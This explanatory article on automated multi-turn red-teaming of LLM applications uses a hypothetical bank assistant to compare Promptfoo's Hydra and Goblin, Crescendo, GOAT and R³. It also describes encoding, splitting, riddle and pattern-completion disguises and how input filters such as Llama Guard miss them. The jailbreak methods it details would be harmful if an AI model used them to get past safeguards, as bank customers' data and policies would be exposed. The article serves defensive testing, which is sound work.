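# Natural-language and adversarial-technique multi-turn red-teaming: how to choose and combine them

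## What are the two kinds of automated multi-turn attacker?

In automated multi-turn red-teaming, a program tests an application that runs on a large language model by playing a hostile user. The program holds whole conversations with the application and tries to make it break its own rules. Red-teaming more broadly also includes manual tests and single-message tests. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), a guide from the security firm NVISO, follows the chipmaker NVIDIA in defining red-teaming as systematic testing of AI models, and of systems that contain them, for vulnerabilities and risky behaviour.

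Automated multi-turn attackers come in two broad kinds. A natural-language attacker uses readable conversation, in which it may persuade, invent a pretext, play a role or gradually raise its demands. An adversarial-technique attacker changes the form of the request, such as by encoding it, splitting it up, or hiding it in a logic problem or in a pattern for the model to complete. One multi-turn test can take dozens of calls to the models involved, so anyone defending an application has to decide how much of each kind to run.

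### A bank's assistant under test

Suppose a bank puts a customer-service assistant on its website. A language model writes the replies. The bank has given it written instructions and tools to look up a balance, list recent transactions, change a postal address and refund a fee. The assistant also has two guardrails, which are filters outside the main model. The input filter checks each customer message before the model receives it, and the output filter checks each reply before the customer sees it. The target of the test is the whole system, including the filters.

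Each test's goal is one specific forbidden result. For the bank, that might be a reply that discloses another customer's transactions, a refund that bank policy rules out, or instructions for a crime unrelated to banking. NVISO divides red-teaming into security testing, which covers the leaked transactions, and content testing, which covers the criminal instructions. A bank will usually care about both, though probably not equally.

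A second language model, the attacker model, writes the hostile messages. A turn is one message and its reply. The assistant may comply, give a harmless answer, or refuse. A refusal can come from the model itself or from a filter that blocks the message before it reaches the model. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safety rules.

A judge, often a third language model with written criteria, then decides whether a reply counts as a failure. Its settings can change the result. Suppose the assistant declines to list a stranger's transactions but confirms that the stranger banks there. According to Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, Amazon's toolkit for testing agents has a default threshold of 0.3, which is low enough to count this partial leak as a breach. A high enough threshold would count the same conversation as a successful defence.

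When the goal is an action, the judge can be ordinary software that checks whether the refund went through. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark of 21 security scenarios for AI agents, uses executable checks for forbidden disclosures, forbidden decisions and simulated actions.

### Hydra and Goblin

The choice between the two kinds of attacker is easiest to see in Promptfoo, an open-source program for testing applications like the bank's. Its users combine plugins with strategies. According to Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies*, a plugin supplies the hostile inputs and the criteria for judging the replies, while a strategy determines how the attack reaches the target. Hydra and Goblin are both strategies, so a tester can use either one to pursue the same goals.

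They also use the same mechanisms. In Promptfoo's *Hydra Multi-turn Strategy*, an attacker agent chooses each message based on the target's earlier replies, backs out of turns that the target refused, and carries successful tactics over to later tests in the same run. Promptfoo's *Goblin Multi-turn Strategy* lists the same three mechanisms. By default, both allow at most ten turns and ten backtracks, and send the target the full transcript with every message.

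That last default matters to the bank if its assistant keeps the conversation on its own server. The tester then has to switch to a mode that sends only the newest message, and in that mode Promptfoo turns backtracking off for both strategies. The attacker can't delete a refusal from the conversation and has to continue after it. A real customer is in much the same position, but can start a new chat.

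Goblin and Hydra differ in what they tell the attacker model to try. Goblin's instructions emphasize exotic encodings, interleaved questions, logic problems and other techniques that might get past filters that look at meaning. Promptfoo describes Hydra as more likely than Goblin to expose weaknesses through natural language. If the goal is to obtain a stranger's transactions, Hydra might start with ordinary questions about shared accounts, then claim a family connection and build on whatever the assistant has already conceded. Goblin might set a puzzle whose solution requires the same records, or write the request in a notation that the input filter does not decode.

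Goblin and Hydra differ in emphasis. Goblin's attacker model can still write a plain sentence, and Hydra's description doesn't rule out encodings. Two runs of the same strategy may therefore mix natural language and adversarial techniques in quite different proportions, so a tester has to read the transcripts to know what the bank's assistant faced.

Promptfoo recommends Hydra for general-purpose coverage, and suggests it where guardrails already block straightforward jailbreaks and the tester needs an attacker that can change course. It recommends Goblin as a complement to Hydra when the target has begun to recognise straightforward multi-turn attacks, or when the application may face more adversarial users. Together, Promptfoo's pages on the two attackers imply a sequence in which testers try simple jailbreaks first, move to Hydra once those fail, and add Goblin once Hydra's approaches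 become too familiar to the target.

The bank doesn't have to follow this order. A tester learns only from results whether the target recognizes an attack, but the bank knows before any test that it has to expect hostile users, because some people would profit from reading other people's accounts. By Promptfoo's own criteria, that is a reason to run Goblin from the start. The recognition criterion is also harder to apply than it looks, because Hydra may fail for different reasons. The input filter may catch its opening messages, or the model may go along with a friendly conversation and then decline the one request that mattered. A change of form might clearly help in the first case, but this is less obvious in the second. The bank can check its filter logs to see which happened.

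### Turns, adaptation and form

People often use the term "multi-turn attack" without distinguishing three properties: how many turns the conversation has, whether the attacker adapts to the replies, and what form the messages take.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) defines a single-turn attack as one prompt and one response, and a multi-turn attack as an interaction in which the attacker can adapt across turns. Its definition of multi-turn therefore includes adaptation as well as length. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products, and compared the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of single prompts or of multi-turn attacks that succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro's ASR rose from 18.10% on single prompts to 73.35% under multi-turn attack, while Amazon's Nova Lite's fell by 34.74 percentage points. The models were tested without the filters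 or instructions a bank would add, and the two sets of attacks differed in more than length. Still, the results suggest that a longer conversation is not always more dangerous.

An attacker can adapt across rounds even when the target has no conversation history. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, the attacker model reads every earlier reply and changes its approach, but the target receives each message as the start of a new conversation, so 15 rounds for the attacker are 15 separate first messages for the target. The ASR was 0–1% counting only the attacker's first message, and rose to 8.3–19.0% over 15 adaptive rounds. Some of that rise may come from repetition alone, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time.

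A multi-turn attack can also be non-adaptive. Strands Agents distinguishes between strategies in which an attacker model writes each message and scripted strategies, which send fixed templates and need no attacker model.

Form can be varied separately from both. Promptfoo's Layer strategy applies a further transformation to each message, and Promptfoo lists it as an option for every turn of a Goblin conversation. Praetorian, a security company, has built a similar tool in which four conversational styles share the same engine for scoring and detecting refusals. In one style, the attacker poses as a casual, curious customer who drifts towards forbidden topics.

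The table classifies six methods by these properties. Crescendo, which began at Microsoft, escalates gradually. Meta is a single-turn agent from Promptfoo, not from the company Meta. It builds up a list of attack types and learns which ones work on a given target.

| Method | Turns the target sees | Adapts to replies? | Form of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 encoding | One | No | Encoded text |
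| Scripted strategy (Strands Agents) | Depends on the script | No | Set by the template |
| Meta | One per attempt | Yes | Varies with the attack type |
| Crescendo | Several | Yes | Natural language |
| Hydra | Several | Yes | Mostly natural language |
| Goblin | Several | Yes | Mostly technical |

Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, differs from Hydra in every column, so comparing their published figures doesn't show that encodings are weak and conversation is strong. Promptfoo gives Base64 an "ASR increase" of 20–30% and Hydra one of 70–90%, but the Base64 test sends one fixed message, whereas Hydra gets ten turns and learns from each. The same list gives only 10–20% to Mischievous User, a multi-turn strategy that simulates a persistent customer in ordinary language, so longer conversations alone evidently don't explain Hydra's higher figure.

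Hydra and Goblin, however, differ only in the last column. Comparing them is therefore an unusually good way to test what the form of a message contributes, if the tester gives both the same goals, target, judge and limits.

### What Promptfoo's advice rests on

The recommendation comes from a vendor, Promptfoo, describing its own product. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, which now describes the tool on its project page as part of OpenAI but still open source. In June, OpenAI began recommending the tool as the replacement for its own Evals product. The advice may still be right, but a company that sells models also owns a widely used tool for attacking them, so independent measurements would be more useful than usual.

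Promptfoo's published figures do little to help choose between strategies. Hydra, Crescendo, GOAT (another adaptive multi-turn attacker, based on research at the company Meta) and even the single-turn Meta agent all have the same wide range, 70–90%, so the figures cannot rank them. What the percentages measure is also not obvious. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* says multi-turn methods add "70–90% more successful attacks", which read literally would raise a success rate of 4% to less than 8%.

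The rise is probably in percentage points, judging by one test that Promptfoo did report in detail. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) reports success rates of 4.3% for direct requests and 78.5% for Hydra, a gap of 74 points. The target was a bare model with its reasoning switched off, and an attack counted as a success if any of its several attempts worked. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* warns that choices about attempts, prompts and judges can move a reported rate by 50 points or more with no change in the attack.

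The GPT-5.2 test compared Hydra with Meta and did not include Goblin, so it doesn't show whether Goblin will find failures that Hydra misses, which is the claim that matters most to the bank. There is some indirect evidence that different attackers find different failures. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacker models, they found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of the three had found alone. However, their attackers were different models, and the gain from giving one model two sets of instructions could be much smaller.

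It is also unclear exactly what Goblin does. Its main description puts encodings, interleaved questions and logic problems first, but the advice on when to use it, further down the same page, mentions "abstract pattern-completion framing". Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy* gives pattern completion more weight, describing an attacker prompt inspired by pattern completion from a few examples, with only "occasional encoding shifts". These could be two summaries of one long prompt, or the prompt may have changed over time. Installing the open-source package does not settle the question, because the attacker agents for both strategies depend on Promptfoo's cloud service.

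The distinction matters to the bank because a filter that decodes Base64 before checking a message may stop an encoded request but not a pattern-completion task in readable text. A Goblin run may not have tested how the bank's input filter handles encodings. If the bank wants to know, it can search the transcripts for encoded turns and, if there are too few, add them with the Layer strategy.

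## How does a natural-language attacker conduct a conversation?

A natural-language attacker starts with a goal. On each turn, it reads the target's last reply, picks an approach and sends a message. A judge scores the new reply, and the program then continues, backtracks or stops. Attackers differ mainly in how they pick the next approach and what they do after a refusal.

### Talking the bank's assistant out of a fee rule

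Suppose the bank's rules allow each customer one refund of a late-payment fee per year. The attacker plays a customer who has already had this year's refund and tries to get a second.

The attacker first asks why the bank charges late fees, and the assistant explains. The attacker then asks when staff make exceptions, and the assistant mentions financial hardship and errors by the bank. Both replies are proper, so the judge gives them low scores. Next, the attacker says a salary payment arrived two days late and asks for the refund. The assistant refuses and cites the yearly limit.

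The program now backtracks. It deletes the request and the refusal from the transcript, and the attacker model tries a smaller step by asking which of those exceptions comes closest to a late salary. The assistant answers that hardship might. The attacker then asks it to apply that exception. If the assistant issues the refund, the test has found a failure and stops. Otherwise the loop continues until the attacker runs out of turns.

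Tools implement these steps differently. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark, breaks multi-turn attackers into five components: a strategy, a message generator, a refinement method, an evaluation function and a control policy that determines when to retry. Foot-in-the-Door, one of the attackers it covers, detects refusals by searching the reply for stock phrases such as an apology, so it would miss a refusal in which the assistant politely changes the subject. Promptfoo's versions of Crescendo and GOAT stop at the first success unless the tester sets them to continue.

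The judge's scores also guide many attackers, so a poor judge can weaken the attack as well as miscount its results. *D-Judge* (2026) uses this as a defence, rewriting the target's replies so that the attacker's judge overrates harmless ones. Against GPT-4o, rewriting only the first reply substantially reduced the success of X-Teaming, an attacker built from several cooperating models. A tester who sees few breaches should therefore check the judge before concluding that the target resisted the attack.

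### Crescendo builds on the target's own replies

The bank conversation follows the pattern of Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) first described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker opens with a general question near the forbidden subject. Each later message refers to something the target has just written and asks for a little more, so the attacker rarely has to name what it is trying to elicit.

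In the automated version, the attacker model receives instructions with examples of successful attacks, the target's latest reply, and a log of earlier questions with summaries of the answers. One judge estimates how much of the task the reply completes. A second judge checks the first one's reasoning, because GPT-4, as the judge, sometimes agreed that a reply had completed the task but declined to call it a success on safety grounds. Another model looks for refusals and blocked messages. When it finds one, the program deletes the question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's log, marked as refused.

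Russinovich and colleagues tested how much backtracking contributes by running 15 tasks against GPT-4 with zero, five or ten backtracks. The effect depended on the task. A political misinformation task succeeded every time without backtracking, while a hate-speech task was hard without it. Allowing 20 rounds instead of ten partly made up for the missing backtracks.

Crescendo's messages can also take a technical form. The demonstration in *Crescendo Attack (Multi-Turn)*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's open-source testing tool PyRIT, passes each message through an emoji converter before sending it. A report that a target "passed Crescendo" should therefore state which converters were used.

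### GOAT picks from a list of techniques

GOAT, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, does not have to escalate gradually. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) gave an attacker model written descriptions of seven techniques and told it to reason before every message. The model notes how the target responded, considers what this means for the goal, chooses one or more techniques, and then writes the message, which is the only part the target sees.

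Two of the techniques are ordinary pretexts: a hypothetical scenario, and a role for the target to play. The other five shape the answer or the layout of the request:

- **Response priming** dictates how the answer should begin.
- **Refusal suppression** forbids the usual wording of a refusal.
- **Topic splitting** places the request among harmless tasks.
- **Dual response** asks for a safe and an unsafe answer side by side.
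- **Opposite intent** asks for a safe answer and then for its reverse.

GOAT is therefore partly a hybrid, because its messages are readable but several depend more on form than on persuasion. Against the bank's assistant, it might describe a training exercise for new staff, ask for one letter declining the refund and one approving it, and then ask the assistant to act on the approval.

GOAT also uses no judge during the conversation. The attacker model estimates its own progress, and a separate judge scores the replies afterwards, so the attacking side makes one model call per turn instead of Crescendo's three. The published algorithm doesn't backtrack either, so a refusal stays in the transcript and the attacker has to work around it.

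### Hydra branches and carries tactics across tests

Like Crescendo, Hydra backtracks after a refusal and explores another branch, but its memory carries over to later conversations. Promptfoo grades each reply and stores the outcome for use in the rest of the scan (all the tests in one run).

If Hydra finds in an early test that the bank's assistant readily accepts claims of hardship, it can open a later test on address changes with the same claim. This is realistic, because real attackers share what works, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Later tests benefit from earlier ones, so their order may matter. A tester who reruns one successful attack on its own starts without Hydra's memory of earlier tests, and may not reproduce the breach. Ten breaches in one scan may also come from Hydra repeatedly exploiting a single weakness.

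Praetorian (2026), a vendor that offers its own versions of these attackers, recommends starting with Crescendo, trying GOAT if Crescendo is too slow, and using Hydra when the target refuses often. This rule of thumb is consistent with how the attackers are designed.

### The results of 2024

Russinovich and colleagues ran automated Crescendo ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks from the AdvBench set, with up to ten rounds per attempt. On average, 56.2% of attempts succeeded against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. Crescendo succeeded at least once on 49 of the 50 tasks against GPT-4 and on all 50 against Gemini Pro. The best of the four rival methods averaged 40.0% against GPT-4 and 42.4% against Gemini Pro. GPT-4 both wrote the attacks and judged them, and the researchers checked only the highest-scoring replies by hand.

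Pavlova and colleagues then compared GOAT with their own version of Crescendo on 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench, another public set. The table gives the ASR for a single conversation and the share of goals for which at least one of ten conversations succeeded.

| Target | Crescendo, one | Crescendo, ten | GOAT, one | GOAT, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.0% | 80.4% | 55.7% | 91.6% |
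| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.7% | 70.9% | 46.6% | 87.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 72.0% | 30.7% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% | 75.6% | 44.9% | 91.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.7% | 84.5% | 59.6% | 96.5% |

GOAT did best on every model, but the conditions favored it. Each method could send only five requests per conversation, a limit the researchers set to fit Llama 2's small context window. Short conversations put gradually escalating attacks at a greater disadvantage, and Pavlova and colleagues found that Crescendo needed more turns to reach its peak. All of these targets are now several generations old, so we can infer little from either set of figures about a model that a bank would deploy today.

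### Why conversation can wear down a refusal

Researchers usually offer three explanations for why multi-turn attacks work. Each message looks harmless on its own, so none triggers a refusal. The model's earlier compliance makes the next step seem natural. And a pretext changes what the request appears to be for.

Before testing any of these, it helps to rule out plain persistence, which gained much less than escalation in one comparison. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 multi-turn methods, compared asking directly, rephrasing the request after each refusal, and escalating from safe, related topics, using the same goals for each. The ASRs were 12%, 18% and 71% against GPT-4o, and 5%, 9% and 44% against Llama 3.3 70B.

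The same researchers also varied the severity and order of the preparatory questions while keeping the number of turns fixed. On four of seven models, questions of rising severity worked better than either mild questions throughout or the same range of severity in random order. With Llama 3, for example, rising severity succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% and 48% for the alternatives. On the other three models, one of the alternatives did equally well. Both Vicuna models, for instance, gave way just as often to mild questions alone.

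Russinovich and colleagues examined a short attack on Llama 2 70B that aimed to elicit a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked about swearing in general, the second asked about the word, and the third asked for a paragraph using "it". The researchers measured success as how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually began a refusal. The third message succeeded 99.9% of the time after both earlier messages, but only 17.3% of the time without the first. When the third message named the word instead of referring back to it, success fell below 1%, even after both earlier messages. The attack therefore depended on both the earlier context and the indirect wording of the final request. However, this was a single conversation with a mild goal, and the first word of a reply is only a proxy for the rest.

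Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, compare the effect to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. A common explanation is that people want to stay consistent with what they have already done. If models worked the same way, it should matter whether the model wrote the earlier replies itself.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found that the earlier turns of a Crescendo conversation generally made a model's internal activity look more harmless while it gave a forbidden answer. They studied five successful conversations, using Llama 3 8B and a version with extra training against jailbreaks. They trained classifiers to tell activity during harmful answers from activity during harmless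 ones, then applied them to the final answer in each conversation, including more of the preceding turns each time. The largest shift toward harmless usually came from adding just one earlier turn.

The researchers then put the whole conversation into a single user message, so that the model no longer appeared to have written any of it. The results were nearly identical. Hiding the content of the model's earlier replies made a difference in some conversations and little in others. When the conversation was replaced with a direct request, the classifiers consistently rated the answer as more harmful. So the text leading up to the request seems to matter more than any commitment by the model. The evidence comes from five conversations with small models, and the classifiers may have responded to some difference other than harmfulness.

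A newer experiment suggests that an attack can often succeed with less of that text than the attacker used. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took successful attacks of up to five turns, removed the earliest messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the target wrote fresh replies. On average, roughly the last half of the messages was enough to get as far as the full attack. For two-turn attacks, the final message alone was enough more than half the time.

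Earlier turns can therefore soften the target or help the attacker find out what to ask. In the bank conversation, the attacker learned from the second reply that hardship counts as an exception. If it had known this at the start, it might have got the refund by mentioning hardship in its first message. A filter that reads the whole conversation may catch gradual softening, but it won't help much against a well-informed opening message.

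The evidence is weakest for pretexts. GOAT opened with a hypothetical scenario in most of its successful conversations with Llama 3.1, but this shows only that the attacker model tended to choose that opening, not that it caused the success. Li and colleagues came closer to showing that a pretext causes success with ActorAttack, which leads up to the forbidden request through a chain of reasoning, so that the request looks like the natural conclusion of a legitimate inquiry. Removing the chain sharply reduced success on all three models they tested, but it also removed some of the context along with the apparent purpose, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the pretext. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (2026) treats the simulated setting and the persuasive cues within it as separate factors, and argues that earlier work had largely neglected how they interact.

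### An attacker that remembers its failures

Backtracking removes a refusal from the conversation the target sees. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) examines what the attacker should remember afterward. Its attacker, R³, deletes any turn that fails to raise the judge's risk score, whether or not the target refused. A separate model maintains a short summary for the attacker of what it has tried, why that failed and which directions remain open.

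The researchers switched off parts of the system and measured the share of goals that succeeded in at least one of five runs, averaged over two pairings of a target with a set of goals. That share was 51.1% for the full system, 35.6% without deletion, and 36.1% with deletion but no memory of the deleted turns, so deletion alone added almost nothing. When the researchers replaced the summary with the raw conversation and the judge's explanation of each failure, the share was 48.3%. Each version had the same limit on messages per run, so extra attempts alone can't easily explain the gap.

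Crescendo's log already kept refused questions, and R³ adds the reasons they were refused. On GPT-4o, R³ succeeded within five runs on nine of the 15 tasks from the original Crescendo study, while Crescendo with the same attacker model succeeded on four. The targets were older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, and a single judge supplied both the risk scores and the verdicts, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems.

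In R³'s logs for one of the two sets of goals, conversations that rose above the lowest fifth of the judge's scale were two to five times as likely to succeed later, but further increases in score added little. Some conversations got stuck near the top of the scale because the program accepted only turns that beat the best score so far. A tester may be able to use a judge's score to tell that the target has begun to engage, but a conversation scoring 80 is not necessarily closer to a breach than one scoring 50.

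### Who holds the transcript

Backtracking works only where the attacker controls the conversation history, so Promptfoo turns it off when the server stores the conversation. Many model interfaces keep no record between requests, so the user's program resends the transcript each time and can leave parts out. Promptfoo's *Session Management* tells testers to replay the transcript only if the target expects it. Palo Alto Networks' *Context-Aware Attack Testing with Multi-Turn Capabilities* describes the same choice, between replaying the transcript and relying on a session stored on the server, in a competing tool.

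The choice affects what a result means. If the bank's server holds the chat but the tester attacks the underlying model by replaying edited transcripts, the attacker can edit the conversation in ways that customers can't. A breach after eight deleted refusals shows that the model can fail, but not that a customer could make it fail in one sitting. Replay can also make the transcript inconsistent with the bank's records. If the assistant changed an address in a turn that the program later deleted, the address stays changed, but the transcript the assistant sees no longer includes the change.

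Editing is realistic for some applications, though. When Russinovich and colleagues attacked public chat services by hand, they edited and resubmitted refused questions in ChatGPT and Gemini, which allowed this. If the bank's web page keeps the transcript in the customer's browser and sends it with every message, a technically skilled customer could alter it.

Even keeping the chat history on the server offers only partial protection, because a customer can open a new chat and resend only the messages that worked. Experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that this often restores the attacker's progress. They also tested restarts on attacks that had failed after five turns, allowing up to five more. Restarting from the best point, with only the messages needed to reach it, raised X-Teaming's ASR by an average of 17.4 percentage points across six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8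 Flash. Continuing from the full failed conversation raised it by 8.8 points.

The bank should therefore test in the mode its customers face and allow the attacker several fresh conversations per goal. The published version of GOAT needs no change for this because it never deletes a turn. A replay test is still useful as a harsher check on the model if the bank reports it separately and states the number of backtracks.

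Novikova and colleagues suggest that the server record refused or abandoned exchanges and make the record available to the model or to a monitor. Bank customers usually log in, so the bank could attach that record to the customer's account and use it in the next chat.

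## What does an adversarial-technique attacker do differently?

An adversarial-technique attacker uses encodings, split requests, tasks and patterns that the target must process before the request makes sense. The bank's input filter might block a plain request for a stranger's transactions but pass the same request in one of these forms.

### Four kinds of disguise

The simplest adversarial technique is to encode the message. A Caesar cipher, for example, can move every letter one place along the alphabet, so "hello" becomes "ifmmp", and a model that works out the rule can decode the message and reply. Morse code, Base64 and leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits, also need decoding. People can barely see some encodings. Homoglyphs are characters from other alphabets that look like ordinary letters, and zero-width characters take up no space on the screen but break up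 the words around them.

An attacker can split a request into pieces that mean little separately. The attacker might define A as "the capital of" in one line and B as "France" in another, and ask for A followed by B in a third. The target has to put the question together before it can answer "Paris".

A task can also hide a key word. A message might pose a riddle about something people open in the rain, then ask for a short poem about the answer, and never use the word "umbrella". Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *The TIP of the Iceberg*, call these Task-in-Prompt attacks. They count decoding as one such task, so the families overlap. They tried ten kinds of task on six models, including GPT-4o. All six models refused four forbidden requests every time when asked directly, but each complied with some disguised version. Riddles and small Python programs often worked better than simple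 ciphers. A filter that searched for the forbidden words caught nothing because the words never appeared.

In a pattern-completion attack, the attacker starts a pattern and leaves the target to supply the next item. If a list pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo and then ends with Italy, a model will usually write "Rome" without being asked a question. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026), the research that inspired Goblin, reports that pattern completion got past GPT-5.4's refusals on 24.0% of requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful goals. Asking directly got past none.

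### When a disguise works

Disguising a request helps the attacker only if the target model recovers the meaning and no safeguard acts on it. A guardrail may be unable to read the disguised text, or the model may read it and comply because its safety training dealt mostly with ordinary text. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) calls the second failure mismatched generalization, meaning that the model's skills extend to a kind of input that its safety training doesn't cover.

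At the bank, an attack would succeed only if the input filter and the model both failed and the output filter missed the reply. The reply may be in plain English even when the request was not, so some attackers also tell the model to disguise its answer. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 jailbreaks, several of which do this.

Common filters do badly on encoded text. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with the toll-road company Transurban on filters for customer-service chatbots much like the bank's. Llama Guard, an open filter model from Meta, blocked 81.64% of harmful requests in plain English, but only 2.55% in Base64 and 4.84% in a Caesar cipher. Adding a decoding step and fine-tuning the filter on examples of jailbreaks raised the block rate to 98.74% for Base64 and 84.91% for the Caesar cipher. However,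 the decoding step handles only Base64, Caesar ciphers and Zulu, and the fine-tuning examples used the same ten attack methods as the test. The bank couldn't expect similar results on an encoding it hadn't prepared for.

Decoding doesn't catch split requests either. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small filter with a Base64 decoder that caught all 100 Base64 prompts in a test. At its default threshold, it caught none of 60 prompts that broke up and rearranged the request. A much lower threshold caught all 60 without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts, so the filter had scored the split requests higher than the harmless prompts, but below the default threshold.

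Another option is to flag strange text without interpreting it. Language models split text into chunks called tokens. A common English word is often a single token, while encoded text tends to break into many short ones. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter that flags text averaging fewer than about three characters per token. The filter adds almost no computation because the model has to split the text into tokens anyway, but it would not catch the umbrella riddle.

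When a filter misses an encoded attack, its internal activity may not reflect the harmful content, or may reflect it even though the filter returns "safe". A decoder should help in the first case, and more training in the second. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to tell the two apart by examining the internal activity of two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, under 19 encodings. Both filters usually caught prompts encoded with zero-width characters. But they estimate that, of every 100 harmful prompts encoded this way, 8 passed Llama Guard 3 and 7 passed WildGuard even though the filter's internal activity reflected the harmful content.

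On true ciphers, neither filter blocked more than 2 prompts in 100, and the researchers couldn't establish why. Their early analysis suggested that Llama Guard detected the content of 77% of prompts in one Caesar cipher but blocked none of them. They dropped this finding because Llama Guard's underlying language model couldn't decode that cipher, so the measurement probably reflected some surface feature of the text.

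### Why a model may decode a request and not refuse it

Encoded requests may avoid refusal because the model recovers their meaning too late. In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), a cipher reduced the internal signal of harmful content by between 66% and 88% in three small models, which then mostly decoded the text or treated it as a puzzle instead of refusing. In Phi-4-mini, the signal recovered in deeper layers, after the point where the researchers had located the trigger for refusal. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about requests in a different script, that models fail to act on meaning they can recover.

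Huang, Li and Tang (2024) suggest a different reason in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*. They taught models random new encodings within the prompt and proposed that decoding, answering and checking for harm compete for the same limited computation. If so, a difficult encoding leaves less computation for checking. Safety training on encoded requests might then help less than it would if the only problem were that earlier training lacked such requests.

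Either way, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity might detect what an outside filter can't. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested such a monitor on five ciphers. The monitor improved sharply, without being retrained, once the researchers had fine-tuned the underlying Llama 3.1 model to read the ciphers. The bank could use such a monitor only if it had access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't usually give.

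### A confused model can look safe

A model that can't decode a request can't carry it out, so its failure to understand looks like good behavior if we only count harmful replies. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) counts failures to understand separately from safe replies. In plain text, the models gave 343 harmful replies. When the researchers encoded those requests, none of the replies were harmful, but 299 were failures to understand, only 34 were safe, and ten were unclear.

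Refusals can mislead in the same way. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), four small open models refused almost every prompt in two encodings they couldn't read, including the harmless prompts. A tester can check for this by sending the bank's assistant an ordinary question in the same encoding. If the assistant answers a Morse code question about opening hours but refuses a forbidden request in Morse code, it has probably recognized the content. If it refuses both, the test shows only that it doesn't handle Morse code. Those refusals protect the bank for now, but they may stop when the bank changes models.

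Decoding skill varied widely even among the leading models of 2024. Maskey and colleagues scored how closely each model's decoded text matched the original, from 0 to 1. On a Caesar cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 and GPT-4o 0.96, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.19 and Mistral Large 0.07. A low ASR for Mistral Large on that cipher would therefore be almost no evidence about its safety training. Claude, however, showed some recognition of content. Averaged over four easy ciphers, it reproduced 71% of harmless texts exactly but only 46% of harmful instructions.

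### A better model may need a better filter

If the bank upgrades the assistant's model but keeps its small filter, the assistant may start answering encoded requests that used to confuse it. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, reports that newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn a new cipher from the prompt alone, whereas earlier attacks of this type had to retrain the model. Using the cipher greatly weakened or entirely bypassed the models' safety behavior.

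*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) found that systems that were better at recovering a hidden instruction were often also more likely to start carrying it out, which it calls the "paradox of improvement". *MetaCipher* (2025), however, tested 21 ciphers on 12 models and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted better than the others. For every non-reasoning model, at least one cipher succeeded on more than 93% of requests, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most robust reasoning model. So greater skill adds to the risk mainly when safety training doesn't keep up.

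The bank could also use a stronger model as its filter, but this helped little in tests by Huang and colleagues. Without a filter, their encodings succeeded on 73.8% of HarmBench requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using Sonnet to check inputs and outputs lowered that by only about 10 percentage points and tripled the number of model calls. A filter built on the weaker Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly every attack but also blocked 96% of harmless requests in the same encodings. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may make better filters.

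In theory, no fast filter can catch everything. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses time-lock puzzles, which nobody can solve in less than a preset amount of time, to study the limits of filtering. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model with enough time can open a puzzle that contains a request, but a much faster filter can't. According to Zhang and colleagues, Fairoze and others used a related result in 2026 to get past the filters of four commercial systems. Ordinary encodings such as Morse code or Base64 don't have this advantage, because a filter can decode them with very little computation.

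### What several turns add to an encoding

Promptfoo warns that fixed encodings, such as its own Base64 strategy, are easy to detect and that model developers have often patched against them. Goblin's attacker model can change technique from one turn to the next, so it isn't limited to one fixed template.

Extra turns let an attacker find out what the target can read. If the bank's assistant answers an encoded greeting, it can probably decode a longer message. A garbled reply suggests that the encoding was too difficult, while a refusal that names the forbidden subject shows that the model understood the message.

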